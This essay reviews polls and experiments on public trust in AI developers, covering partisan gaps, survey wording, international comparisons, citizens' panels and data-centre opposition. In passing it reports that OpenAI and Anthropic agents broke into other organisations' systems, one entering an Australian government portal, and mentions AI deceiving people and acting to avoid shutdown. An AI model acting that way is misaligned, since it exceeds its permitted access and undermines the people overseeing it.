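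Veleonis is an advisory firm and co/efficient sells polling and political messaging, so both stand to gain if companies worry about public opinion. Their stated margin of error, ±2.5 points, does not account for weighting.

### Old products and famous executives

Russell Brandom, an editor at the news site TechCrunch, argues that people distrust Meta's plans for AI because of what they have seen of social media. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) quotes his essay and a post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes that go back decades. Amodei has an interest in this explanation, since it puts most of the blame on other companies. But it would help explain why voters view Anthropic negatively even though it has never run a social network. They may also dislike what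 Anthropic is building. A pollster could test this by describing the same AI project to all respondents but naming the company to only half. If the name made little difference, the company's past would not be the main problem.

An executive can also change a company's rating without any change in the company's work. Axios' *Tesla's tumbling brand reputation* (2025) reports that Tesla fell from 8th in the Harris ranking in 2021 to 95th in 2025, when it came last for "character". SpaceX's reputation fell too, and Republicans thought better of both companies than Democrats did. Axios attributes this to Elon Musk's political activism. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) lists Tesla among the companies whose scores had risen most. Musk also runs xAI, so xAI's rating presumably includes opinions about his politics, his cars and the social network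 X.

Ratings of executives depend heavily on the answer options a pollster offers. In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published a survey of Americans aged 18 to 34. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, gives the question as "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names* reports that 1,088 people took part and a majority distrusted each of the nine leaders. The table compares the results for four of them with their net ratings (positive minus negative) in the survey of registered voters.

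| Executive | Company | Net rating among registered voters | Young adults who "don't trust" him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | −3 | 65% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | −33 | 76% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | −51 | 69% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | −66 | 71% |

Amodei does better than Altman and Zuckerberg among voters, but worse than both among young adults. Age may explain some of this, but a more likely reason is that the CNBC poll of young adults seems to have had no "don't know" option, since its figures for Nadella (35% trust, 65% don't trust) add up to 100%. A young person who had never heard of Amodei would probably choose "don't trust". If 60% didn't know who he was and the other 40% were evenly divided, 80% would be counted as not trusting him, although only 20% had anything against him. In a net rating, people who had never heard of him would count for neither side.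 Name recognition can't be the whole explanation, though, because Nadella is less famous than Zuckerberg and did best in both polls.

On 13 November 2026, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about "the leaders of major AI companies" as a group. This avoids giving an executive a low rating just for being little known, but respondents may answer about whichever leader they have heard of most. Because the question says "in general", they may also consider that leader's politics and private life. Someone could rate Musk as untrustworthy in general and still expect xAI's engineers to test a model properly.

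### Why Republicans now rate AI companies higher

In the Harris ranking, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios reports that the party gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X. Anthropic's party gap was 1 point in 2026. The Washington Times (2026) notes that this was the company's first year in the poll, so there is no earlier gap to compare.

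For comparison, the grocery chain Trader Joe's scored 82.9 among Democrats and 81.1 among Republicans in 2025, a gap of 1.8 points (Axios, 2025). In 2026 the average gap for the ten highest-rated companies was 2.3 points, Axios reports. Chance alone could produce gaps of this size. If 130 people from each party rated a company, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about ±5 points. A company that both parties viewed identically would still show an average gap of about 2. On these assumptions, Anthropic's 1-point gap can't be distinguished from zero or from a gap of 4 or 5. OpenAI's 12-point gap, and its rise of 11 points since 2024, are too large to be chance. The Harris Poll refined its scoring model in 2026, according to Axios, which makes the comparison with 2024 less exact. But the new model would have widened the party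 gap only if it gave more weight to matters on which the parties disagree.

Republicans were already less distrustful of AI companies than Democrats in late 2025, though majorities in both parties distrusted them. *National AI Toplines* (2025), by the American advocacy group Demand Progress, reports an online survey that asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted the companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety". Among Republicans, 18% trusted them and 58% did not, compared with 8% and 78% among Democrats.

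Between Pew's two surveys, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, but the national share rose from 62% to 67%. Democrats must therefore have become much more doubtful. If the two parties were the same size and included everybody, the Democratic share would have risen from about 54% to about 73%. National confidence in companies hardly changed, so if Republicans gained confidence in them, Democrats must have lost about as much.

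The simplest explanation is that people follow their party's leaders. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and embraced the AI industry, and Altman stood beside him at the White House that month to announce a huge data-centre project. Anthropic angered the administration in early 2026 by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. This explanation only partly fits the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. If people simply followed their leaders, Democrats should rate Anthropic much higher than Republicans do, but they do not. Perhaps Republicans who had warmed to AI in general also came to view Anthropic somewhat more favourably.

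Worry about jobs could also produce a party gap. Axios reports that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages, and suggests that the shift partly reflects the worries of young people, who lean left. Age explains very little of this eight-point gap. In Generation Z, 42% expected AI to harm the prospects of people like them, compared with 33% of millennials, 39% of Generation X and 37% of baby boomers. Even if Generation Z made up 20% of Democrats and only 10% of Republicans, age would create a party gap of less than one point. Democrats may have other reasons to fear for their jobs, but Anthropic's products could replace the same office workers as OpenAI's, and Anthropic shows no comparable party gap.

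John Gerzema, the Harris Poll's chief executive, describes a divide over whether AI is "a benefactor or a 'broligarchy'", meaning rule by a few very rich men in technology. If Democrats mainly resent that concentration of wealth, they may not keep exempting Anthropic, which has since gone public at a valuation of about $2 trillion. If their opinion of Anthropic falls in the 2027 ranking while its quarrel with the administration continues, that would be some evidence that resentment of wealth matters more than party loyalty.

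An experiment could show more clearly whether people take cues from politicians when they rate AI companies. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents that the president had praised a little-known AI company, then ask everyone to rate it. If the praise raised the company's score among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats, respondents would be following political cues. Interviewing the same people before and after a change of president would show whether their opinions of the companies also changed. Until someone runs these studies, an OpenAI executive should be wary of treating the Republican score as earned trust. It may depend on a politician's goodwill, and the company could lose it even if it operated as safely as before.

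### Britain

Britain offers a rough comparison with the United States, because its politics has no close equivalent of the alliance between Trump and the AI industry. In a YouGov poll from autumn 2026, supporters of different British parties differed relatively little in their view of AI companies, according to TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. If left-wing opinions were enough to make people dislike these companies, Britain should show a wide gap too, so the poll is modest evidence that the gap between American parties has causes specific to the United States.

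YouGov asked how favourable people felt towards various industries. The table shows the percentage with a very or somewhat unfavourable opinion of each.

| Industry | Unfavourable |
|---|---|
| Social media companies | 64% |
| AI companies | 59% |
| Energy utilities | 54% |
| Arms manufacturers | 52% |
| Big Tech | 50% |
| News media | 50% |
| Fast food | 49% |

YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular than AI companies. The nine-point difference between AI companies and Big Tech is odd because Google, Microsoft and Meta belong to both groups. Britons seem to think better of the same companies when the label brings to mind email and shopping instead of AI.

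These figures measure liking, although TechRadar's headline mentions trust. The two can differ, because a household can resent its energy supplier's prices and still feel safe with the boiler at home.

Daily AI users were the only group in which more people viewed the companies favourably (41%) than unfavourably (34%). The unfavourable share was 52% among weekly users, 55% among less frequent users and 76% among people who had never used AI. TechRadar concludes that using AI probably has the greatest influence on how people see the companies. It could equally be that people who already like the companies use their products more. Among former users, 69% were unfavourable. Either the experience put them off, or they already disliked the companies and soon stopped using AI.

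British opinion may have worsened quickly. In January 2025, YouGov asked 5,697 adults about technology companies "that create artificial intelligence (AI) models" (*How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies*, 2025). If the published figures follow YouGov's usual order of answers, 40% were unfavourable. But YouGov called them technology companies, and the difference between opinions of AI companies and Big Tech suggests that the label alone could explain part of the increase in unfavourable views.

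### What the international surveys ask

Reports about trust around the world often combine very different questions. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) refers to surveys "on both sides of the Atlantic" and to distrust of technology executives. In the text republished by Youboox, the ratings of executives come from the CNBC poll of young Americans, so the article doesn't show what Europeans think of Altman or Amodei.

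Three larger projects cover many countries. Edelman, a public relations firm, and Ipsos, a polling company, repeat their surveys regularly. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, a consulting firm, published a global study in 2025. Realtid's *AI skulle vinna världen, istället växer misstron*, a Swedish news report, gives recent results from Edelman and Ipsos. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reproduces the statements from Ipsos's survey.

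| Survey | What it asks about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edelman | Trust in AI | 32% in the United States, 36% in Britain, 39% in Germany, 76–77% in India and Nigeria, 72–87% in China |
| Ipsos | Excitement and nervousness about products that use AI; whether companies that use AI will protect personal data | More excitement in Asia and Latin America, more nervousness in Europe and North America |
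| Melbourne and KPMG | Willingness to trust AI systems | 46% of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries; 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones |

None of these results measures trust in the companies that build the most capable AI. The Ipsos statement about companies comes closest, but it covers only whether companies that use AI, including banks and airlines, will protect personal data.

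Trust in AI and trust in its makers are easy to confuse, even within one series of surveys. Realtid reports that trust in AI worldwide fell from 61% in 2019 to 49% in Edelman's latest survey, but press coverage in 2024 described the same 61% as trust in AI *companies*. If Edelman changed the question between the two surveys, the new wording could explain some of the 12-point fall.

People in different countries may also have different things in mind when they say they trust AI. In China, they may think of DeepSeek or Alibaba, and perhaps of a government they expect to control those companies. In the United States, they are more likely to think of ChatGPT, and Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI less than people in any other country surveyed. A Chinese respondent's stated trust in AI therefore does not show that she would depend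 on OpenAI.

Still, one questionnaire is unlikely to explain the general pattern. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys, also found that people in China and India were often more positive than those in Britain and the United States. Edelman also asked people whether they embraced or rejected the growing use of AI. *Why people don't trust AI and what to do about it* reports that 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it in the United States, while 54% embraced it and 10% rejected it in China. The direction of the difference is well supported, but its size is much less certain.

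### Why the scores may not be comparable

Edelman's figures for China differ by 15 points between measurements, about twice the gap between the United States and Germany. Britain's four-point lead over the United States is therefore too small to justify ranking it higher. The gap of at least 40 points between the United States and China is much harder to dismiss, though several things could exaggerate it.

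People in some countries agree more readily with whatever statement a pollster reads out, or choose the ends of a scale more often. Some languages may also have no exact equivalent for "trust", and a word closer to "rely on" or "believe in" would get different answers. In a country where criticising official policy can be risky, some people will give a favourable answer about a technology the government promotes, even in an anonymous survey.

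Online surveys can also distort comparisons between countries. They reach most kinds of people in Britain, but in India or Nigeria they are more likely to reach educated people in cities, who may have gained more from AI than their neighbours. If 40% of a country's adults were online and 76% of them trusted AI, while only 40% of the others did, the true national figure would be about 54%, but an online survey would report 76%. Weighting by age and sex might not correct this.

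Researchers can reduce the effect of national answering habits by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary company, such as one that found a fault in its AI, delayed the release by a month and told the public afterwards. Suppose Americans gave this company 4 out of 10 for trustworthiness and Indians gave it 6. If Americans gave real AI companies 5 and Indians gave them 7, the two-point difference could come entirely from how each group uses the scale. The method works only if both groups understand the description in the same way and each judges the real companies by the same standards as the imaginary one.

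Another approach is to compare AI companies with other industries within each country, as YouGov did in Britain. If people in a country tend to give high ratings, they would also rate supermarkets and banks highly, so the rank of AI companies among industries would be more informative than their score. Even a high rank would not show whether people would accept superintelligence from a foreign company. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so a company seeking the trust of Indians or Nigerians would probably be accountable to another country's government.

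## What the public asks of AI developers

A developer learns from a low trust score that it has a problem but not how to solve it. Pollsters look for an answer by asking people what conditions they would set. Experimenters give groups of people different information about an AI system or its maker and compare their reactions. Organisers of citizens' panels give a small group time to study the subject, then ask its members what they want.

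### The poll behind the Statement

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the Statement on Superintelligence. The firm Bryson Gillette conducted it online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", which could independently match skilled specialists across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best people at virtually all intellectual tasks. They then said how each should be developed. The table is based on the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) and its summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

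| How companies should develop it | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 40% | 34% |
| A middle position, which the Institute calls "ambiguous" | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| Remaining respondents | about 4% | about 4% |

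(The figures for normal business processes come from subtracting the 5% from the total that the Institute calls "bought in".)

The Institute's headline figure of 64% against superhuman AI until it is safe combines two groups with different demands. The 34% who made safety their condition might change their minds if a developer produced good enough evidence of it, but the other 30% rejected superhuman AI altogether. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports the two groups separately, although the Institute funds Transformer's publisher. Because the 34% asked for safety rather than public consent, their answers support the Statement's demand for scientific consensus more directly than its demand for public buy-in.

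The 5% is questionable too. The Institute describes it as support for the "status quo of fast, unregulated development", but the people who chose this answer wanted development as quickly as possible. Those who chose normal business processes could just as reasonably say they support the status quo, since that is roughly how companies build AI now. Counting both answers gives about 16% for superhuman AI, which is still a small minority but three times the published figure. The Institute's report is also inconsistent about support for expert-level AI, which is "just under 1-in-10" in the opening summary and 17% in the detailed results.

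Respondents also rated lists of benefits and risks, and the listed risks of superhuman AI included human extinction. If the lists came before the question on development, as they do in the report, people who had just considered extinction may have answered more cautiously. Some preparation was unavoidable, since many respondents would not have known what superhuman AI meant. But Bryson Gillette could have measured the effect by giving half the sample the lists after the question.

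In another part of the poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. Respondents rated each policy separately, so they could support several. Among people who knew least about AI's abilities, heavy regulation and an immediate pause were the two most popular policies, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development. Some of them probably supported incompatible policies. Regulation "like software" was nearly as popular as regulation "like pharmaceuticals", and men preferred it, though software makers face far less compulsory testing than drug companies. Many people seem to like the word "regulation" without having a particular level of strictness in mind.

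The poll can't show whether learning about AI makes people more cautious. The Institute stresses that knowledgeable people were more cautious, and 72% of those with high scores on its test of what AI can already do opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. But people earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so anyone who had read about the dangers of AI would tend both to score well and to be worried. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, and those who used AI every day, were more favourable to development than average.

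The AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) says that most voters preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban or no rules. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These results are compatible with the earlier poll, because a standard that nobody knows how to meet has the same effect as a ban. But they suggest that many people would rather set a condition for advanced AI than reject it permanently.

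### Safety or the lead over other countries

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. The headline is stronger than the finding, because people can worry that companies have done too little without having concluded that they have.

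The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* also reports that 73% of respondents chose safe and responsible development as more important for the United States than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% chose staying ahead. The two figures of 73% need not describe the same people, and the overlap could be as small as 46% of the sample. More respondents thought slowing down AI development would be a good thing (55%) than a bad thing (13%), and the rest were unsure or did not answer. Most wanted federal officials to have a major role in setting safety standards.

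Only about 4% of respondents did not choose between safety and the lead over other countries, but nearly a third gave no opinion on slowing development. A year earlier, in Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 20% were also unsure about the more basic question of whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, for example to develop weapons or blackmail users. Sixty-three percent thought it could, and 17% thought it could not. Developers should not assume that all of the 73% who put safety first hold a firm view.

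Reuters also found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since it began asking in March. NDTV Profit gives the poll's margin of error as three points, so the margin on a change between two polls would be about four points. The rise could be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that the summer's disclosures made people more hostile.

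### What people put first

Almost everyone will say that safety, privacy and jobs are all important. Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates large companies, tried to find out which matters most. Its researchers used maximum difference scaling, in which people see a few statements at a time and pick the most and least important. The researchers then calculated a weight for each statement from many such choices. Because people can't put everything first, this method shows priorities that an ordinary rating scale would hide.

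Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* reports a March 2026 survey of 2,012 American adults. Their three highest priorities were preventing harm, deception and manipulation; keeping humans in charge; and protecting personal data. They ranked the use of AI for advances in health, education and engineering above concerns about lost jobs and the environment. This fits poorly with polls, including Anthropic's, in which job loss is the most common fear. But people can fear job loss without demanding that companies address it, and they may expect the government to deal with unemployment.

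Just Capital also examined the disclosures of 110 companies, most of which had good records on reporting. The public wants companies to prevent harm, deception and manipulation, but only 16 mentioned doing so, while 27 mentioned human oversight and 37 mentioned customers' privacy. This may be because a company can describe its privacy policy more easily than it can show that its chatbot does not manipulate people.

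Just Capital's survey doesn't test its conclusion that the public will be more likely to trust companies that meet these priorities. A person may rank human control first and still not believe any company that claims to have it. The respondents were also volunteers. The weights show only how the statements rank against one another, so the ranking could look the same whether people considered all of them essential or all of them trivial.

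A more specific demand is that developers get consent before training models on people's work. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners whether companies should be allowed to train models on publicly available material without the copyright holder's explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against and 4% in favour, compared with 64% and 31% among practitioners. A developer could obtain consent to use people's writing or pictures, at least from those it could find, and outsiders could check some of its records.

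The size of the gap is uncertain, because Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people exchange surveys. Most respondents were European, and 30% of the public group worked in technology. Some 83% of the public group said AI was having a negative effect on society, more than twice the share in the Reuters poll. They may have joined because they already had strong opinions. The practitioners were a mixture of academics and company staff, so their answers may not represent the views of frontier developers. Even so, 46% of the practitioners thought AI's present effect was negative, and 51% expected a negative effect in the future.

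### Experiments on what changes trust

When people tell a pollster what would reassure them, they are predicting their own reaction. An experiment can test the prediction.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues studied how certification labels affect trust in AI. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census population. A label showing that an AI system had passed an audit increased people's trust in the system and their willingness to use it, especially where a mistake would be serious. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about whether the system worked well.

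People care about who issues a label for an AI model. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of such labels, the most popular idea was a label from an unbiased third party. One interviewee wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Others feared that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. Another interviewee separated trust in AI in general from trust in the performance information on one model's label. A frontier developer therefore can't assume that a good label on its chatbot will make people trust its plans for superintelligence.

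Experiments on AI have measured several different things, and only one of those in the table measured trust in the company.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | Whether an AI system had a certification label | Trust in the system and willingness to use it | Higher with a label, especially when the stakes were high |
| Nikolova and Angrisani | Whether news concerned AI or other science | Trust in the advance | Lower for AI |
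| Prissé and colleagues | The description of a company that makes AI | Trust in the company | Higher with transparency and public communication |
| Lundgren and Tallberg | The aim and authority behind a proposed rule | Choice between rules | Safety beat innovation by 12 points |

For *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) surveyed 1,491 people from a nationally representative American panel. Respondents trusted advances in AI less than advances in other sciences, which suggests that good news about the technology is not enough to close the gap. The result is weak evidence about trust in developers, because a reader can doubt a discovery without blaming the company that made it.

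In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho varied a company's characteristics in short descriptions, known as vignettes. They examined several sources of trust, including benevolence, data quality, and standards and guidelines. This comes close to what a developer needs to know, which is how a company's characteristics affect trust in it. But people in a vignette experiment usually take the description as true, so if it says a company is transparent, they don't have to wonder what the company left out of its system card. A real company's claim to be transparent could have a much smaller effect, particularly on people who already distrust it.

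Almost no experiments have studied trust in frontier developers. Researchers do not yet know how much it changes when people hear about an audit of a named company, a new law or an admission of failure. An admission could have opposite effects on the qualities that Mayer and colleagues distinguished. When OpenAI announced that its agent had entered an Australian government portal, the company showed some honesty but also a lack of control. Answers to a single question about trust might not change even if people had come to think the company more honest and less competent, so researchers would need to ask about each quality separately.

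Experiments on audit labels should also test whether people respond to the quality of the evidence. A label might raise trust by 15 points whether it reports a three-week audit that took the company's word for most things or a year of inspections with full access. Companies would then have good reason to buy the cheaper audit. The public needs a label that raises trust more for developers that deserve it, and researchers can't identify one by testing only one level of audit.

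### Choosing between rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared pairs of imaginary rules for AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The rules varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether they were national or international. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers separate the effect of each feature.

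Across all pairs, people chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first (about 56% against 44%). In some pairs, both rules had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. If the researchers assigned the aims independently, this would have been true of half the pairs, and people would have chosen safety in about 62% of the others. This preference is clear but weaker than the 73% in the Reuters poll, partly because people were also weighing other features of the rules.

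The preference for governments over firms was only about a quarter as strong. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments, Indians and South Africans had no significant preference, and Brazilians slightly favoured firms. For AI in the workplace, people showed no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private authorities where the state is poorly equipped to govern a complex technology.

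### Citizens' panels and public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that promotes public participation in decisions about technology, recruited about 1,000 American adults to write rules for a chatbot. The participants resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. They proposed 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. The organisers turned the rules with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model.

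About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to disabled people. Anthropic trained a test model on the public's version. It performed about as well as a model trained on the company's version and showed less social bias. The following year Anthropic, which did not have to adopt any of the public's principles, added one, on disability rights, to the constitution of its commercial models.

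Other companies and organisers have held comparable exercises.

| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, matched to the population | How a chatbot should behave | A test model, and later one principle in the commercial models |
| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Principles for chatbots | Advice to Meta |
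| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 people drawn by lot | How to govern AI | Recommendations to government, industry and others |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people drawn by lot, over three weekends | The future of AI in Europe | Advice to Belgian and European officials |
| OpenAI, 2025 | More than 1,000 people around the world | How its models should answer | Changes to some of its rules for models |

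Developers did not have to follow the results of any of these exercises, and the companies asked only about how their products should behave. Participants could say how a chatbot should discuss politics or treat a disabled user, but not whether the company should build a more powerful system, when it should stop or who should inspect it. The exercises are therefore evidence that ordinary people can give usable answers about a technical product, but not that the public has accepted a developer's larger aims, since the companies didn't ask about those.

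The British panel had a wider subject. Its eleven members attended events around the international AI Safety Summit of November 2023, then asked for a global AI governance body that includes citizens and a British system with citizens at the centre of its decisions. They wanted a continuing part in decisions, which a company cannot provide by publishing better test results. Eleven people are far too few to represent a country, but their requests show what people can ask for when an organiser does not limit the discussion to a product.

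Random selection does not remove all bias, because people who accept the invitation may be more interested in technology, or more willing to trust institutions, than those who refuse. Taking part can also change people's views. In Meta's exercise, more participants viewed AI positively after discussing it. That change is useful evidence of informed opinion if the briefing was fair, but a developer that chooses the speakers and subject could produce the same change by leaving out its failures.

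A company could give such a panel more than an advisory role without giving it complete control. It could promise beforehand to adopt any recommendation with two-thirds support or publish its reasons for refusing within a month. The public could then count how often it refused. The promise would still be voluntary, but people would easily notice if the company broke it.

### Does trust follow regulation?

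*The Sanction of Authority* (Knowles and Richards, 2021) argues that companies will not win public trust by explaining their technology. Most people encounter AI because a bank, employer or government has chosen to use it, often without their knowledge. They can't judge each system's ability, benevolence and integrity, and refusing to use AI themselves would not protect them from it. Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can trust or distrust only the wider arrangement of rules, inspectors and penalties, which they call "AI-as-an-institution".

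The model comes from the sociologist Anthony Giddens and has three parts. People need recognisable signs of trustworthiness, such as a doctor's white coat. They need to see norms at work, with consequences for those who break them. And they need to know that someone can enforce those norms. If one part fails, the others lose their value. For example, people have little reason to trust a certificate if every company issues its own, or a law if no regulator can understand the systems it covers.

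Knowles and Richards argue that developers should write technical documents for expert auditors and tell the public that the auditors exist. They suggest that explaining how a model works to everyone could reduce trust, because it would imply that people must judge the model's safety themselves. They recommend announcing when an authority finds and withdraws a harmful system. They also advise against grand promises about what AI will one day do, though many developers have since made them.

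The evidence on labels fits the theory well. People want an outsider to issue them, and a simple sign of approval can raise trust without explaining how a system works. Brundage and colleagues also cite polling in which Americans preferred independent expert evaluation of AI to both companies' own assessments and direct testing by the government. This polling, together with the small preference for governments over firms in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, suggests that people want someone independent and competent to check AI, but not necessarily the state.

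That is a problem for regulation in the United States, where most adults have little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. A regulator that people distrust can do little to make them trust a company. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes independent certification as a complement to regulation, so that buyers, investors and regulators can tell which companies have proved their claims. This might help where the government is unpopular, provided that the certifier earns a better reputation. But the proposal is mainly about signals to markets, and a certificate that satisfies investors may mean nothing to someone who has never heard of the certifier.

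Wanting regulation is also different from trusting the companies it would apply to. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used American survey data from 2023 to study support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. Support tended to be higher among people who trusted the government and lower among people who trusted AI companies. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between either kind of trust and agreement that AI requires regulation. The difference may come from the questions, since someone who trusts a company may welcome safety rules but object to a ban on its work. Neither study measured trust before and after a law came into force, which a test of Knowles and Richards' main claim would require.

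Comparing countries is a poor way to test whether enforcing regulation raises trust in AI. In Edelman's surveys, trust in AI was somewhat higher in Germany, which is subject to the European Union's AI law, than in the United States, which has no comparable federal law. But it was about twice as high in India and Nigeria as in Germany, and stricter enforcement probably doesn't explain that. Differences in expected economic growth and in how people answer surveys could easily hide any effect of regulation. Researchers would learn more by interviewing the same people in one country before a new law, after it took effect, and again after a regulator had punished a large company. If enforcement builds trust, the punishment should raise trust in AI as a whole, even if it lowers trust in the company.

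The argument against public explanation remains untested too. Prissé and colleagues' result concerns openness about how a company behaves, which differs from explaining how its model works, so it doesn't test the argument even though it appears to contradict it. Knowles and Richards themselves want people to hear about failures and the responses to them. An experiment could compare three messages about the same company: an explanation of its model, a report of an independent inspection and a description of a fine it had paid.

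Knowles and Richards wrote about AI that is already part of ordinary life. Inspectors can remove a biased loan system, and courts can build up precedents from many such cases, so people see the rules working over time. With superintelligence, inspectors and courts might not get that many cases. Knowles and Richards also want people to live "unconcerned and unharmed" by AI without needing technical knowledge. That is a sensible goal for a bank's software. But if people are unconcerned about superintelligence because they assume an inspector is dealing with it, they have not agreed that anyone should build it.

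## Whether distrust changes what people and governments do

If the practical argument for seeking public trust is right, people who distrust AI companies will withhold something the companies need, such as their business, land or votes. So far they have not withheld their business. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 randomly chosen American adults, conducted between 19 and 23 March 2026. In it, 51% said they had used AI to research a topic they were curious about, up from 37% in April 2025. The margin of error was ±3.3 points, so a 14-point rise is very unlikely to be chance.

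### Using what one does not trust

Trust in AI's answers did not rise with use. In 2026, 21% thought they could trust information generated by AI most or almost all of the time, compared with 22% when Quinnipiac University (2025) asked a year earlier. Those figures measure trust in the accuracy of what a chatbot writes. Quinnipiac also asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests, which comes closer to measuring trust in developers. Only 5% said yes in either year. The share who said no rose from 37% to 47%, while the share who did not know enough to say fell from 54% to 46% (Quinnipiac University, 2026). People who made up their minds during the year seem mostly to have decided against the developers. Among those who said they knew a great deal about AI, 64% said no and 9% said yes.

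Using an unreliable tool can be sensible, although Chetan Jaiswal, one of the university's computer scientists, called the gap between use and trust a contradiction. Suppose a question takes 20 minutes to research by hand, while asking a chatbot and checking its answer takes five. If three in ten answers are wrong and the user then has to do the research anyway, she still spends only 11 minutes per question on average. This works because she can check the answer and a mistake does little harm, neither of which would be true of a decision to switch on a superintelligence.

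People also seem to depend on AI less when more is at stake. In the 2026 poll, 20% had used AI for medical advice. Even if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, only 3% would want to rely on it alone, and 81% would want both the tool and a human.

Some people have little choice about using AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, about a third of employed people, including 49% of white-collar workers, said they used AI in their jobs, though the poll did not ask whether their employers required it. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, so people can use AI without choosing to. Others may use it out of habit, or because they are competing with people who do.

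A developer with a hundred million users can claim that its product is useful, but not that its users consent to its plans. YouGov found in February 2026 that 63% of Americans had used AI, only 23% used it regularly, and a majority thought companies were investing too much in it. These figures imply that at least one adult in eight had used AI and also thought the investment excessive. Any of them who pay for a subscription help fund the next model, whether or not they want it built.

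Quinnipiac's figures also show no sign of a mass boycott, since the share of people who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. A boycott of one developer could succeed without affecting that figure, because customers could switch to a competitor. Such a boycott might change how the company behaved, but it would not slow the industry.

### Refusing data centres

Opponents of data centres have had far more effect. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports a total of $156 billion for all of 2025. Both totals include delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, and a developer refused in one county may build in another. Some developers have also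 sued to overturn refusals, with some success.

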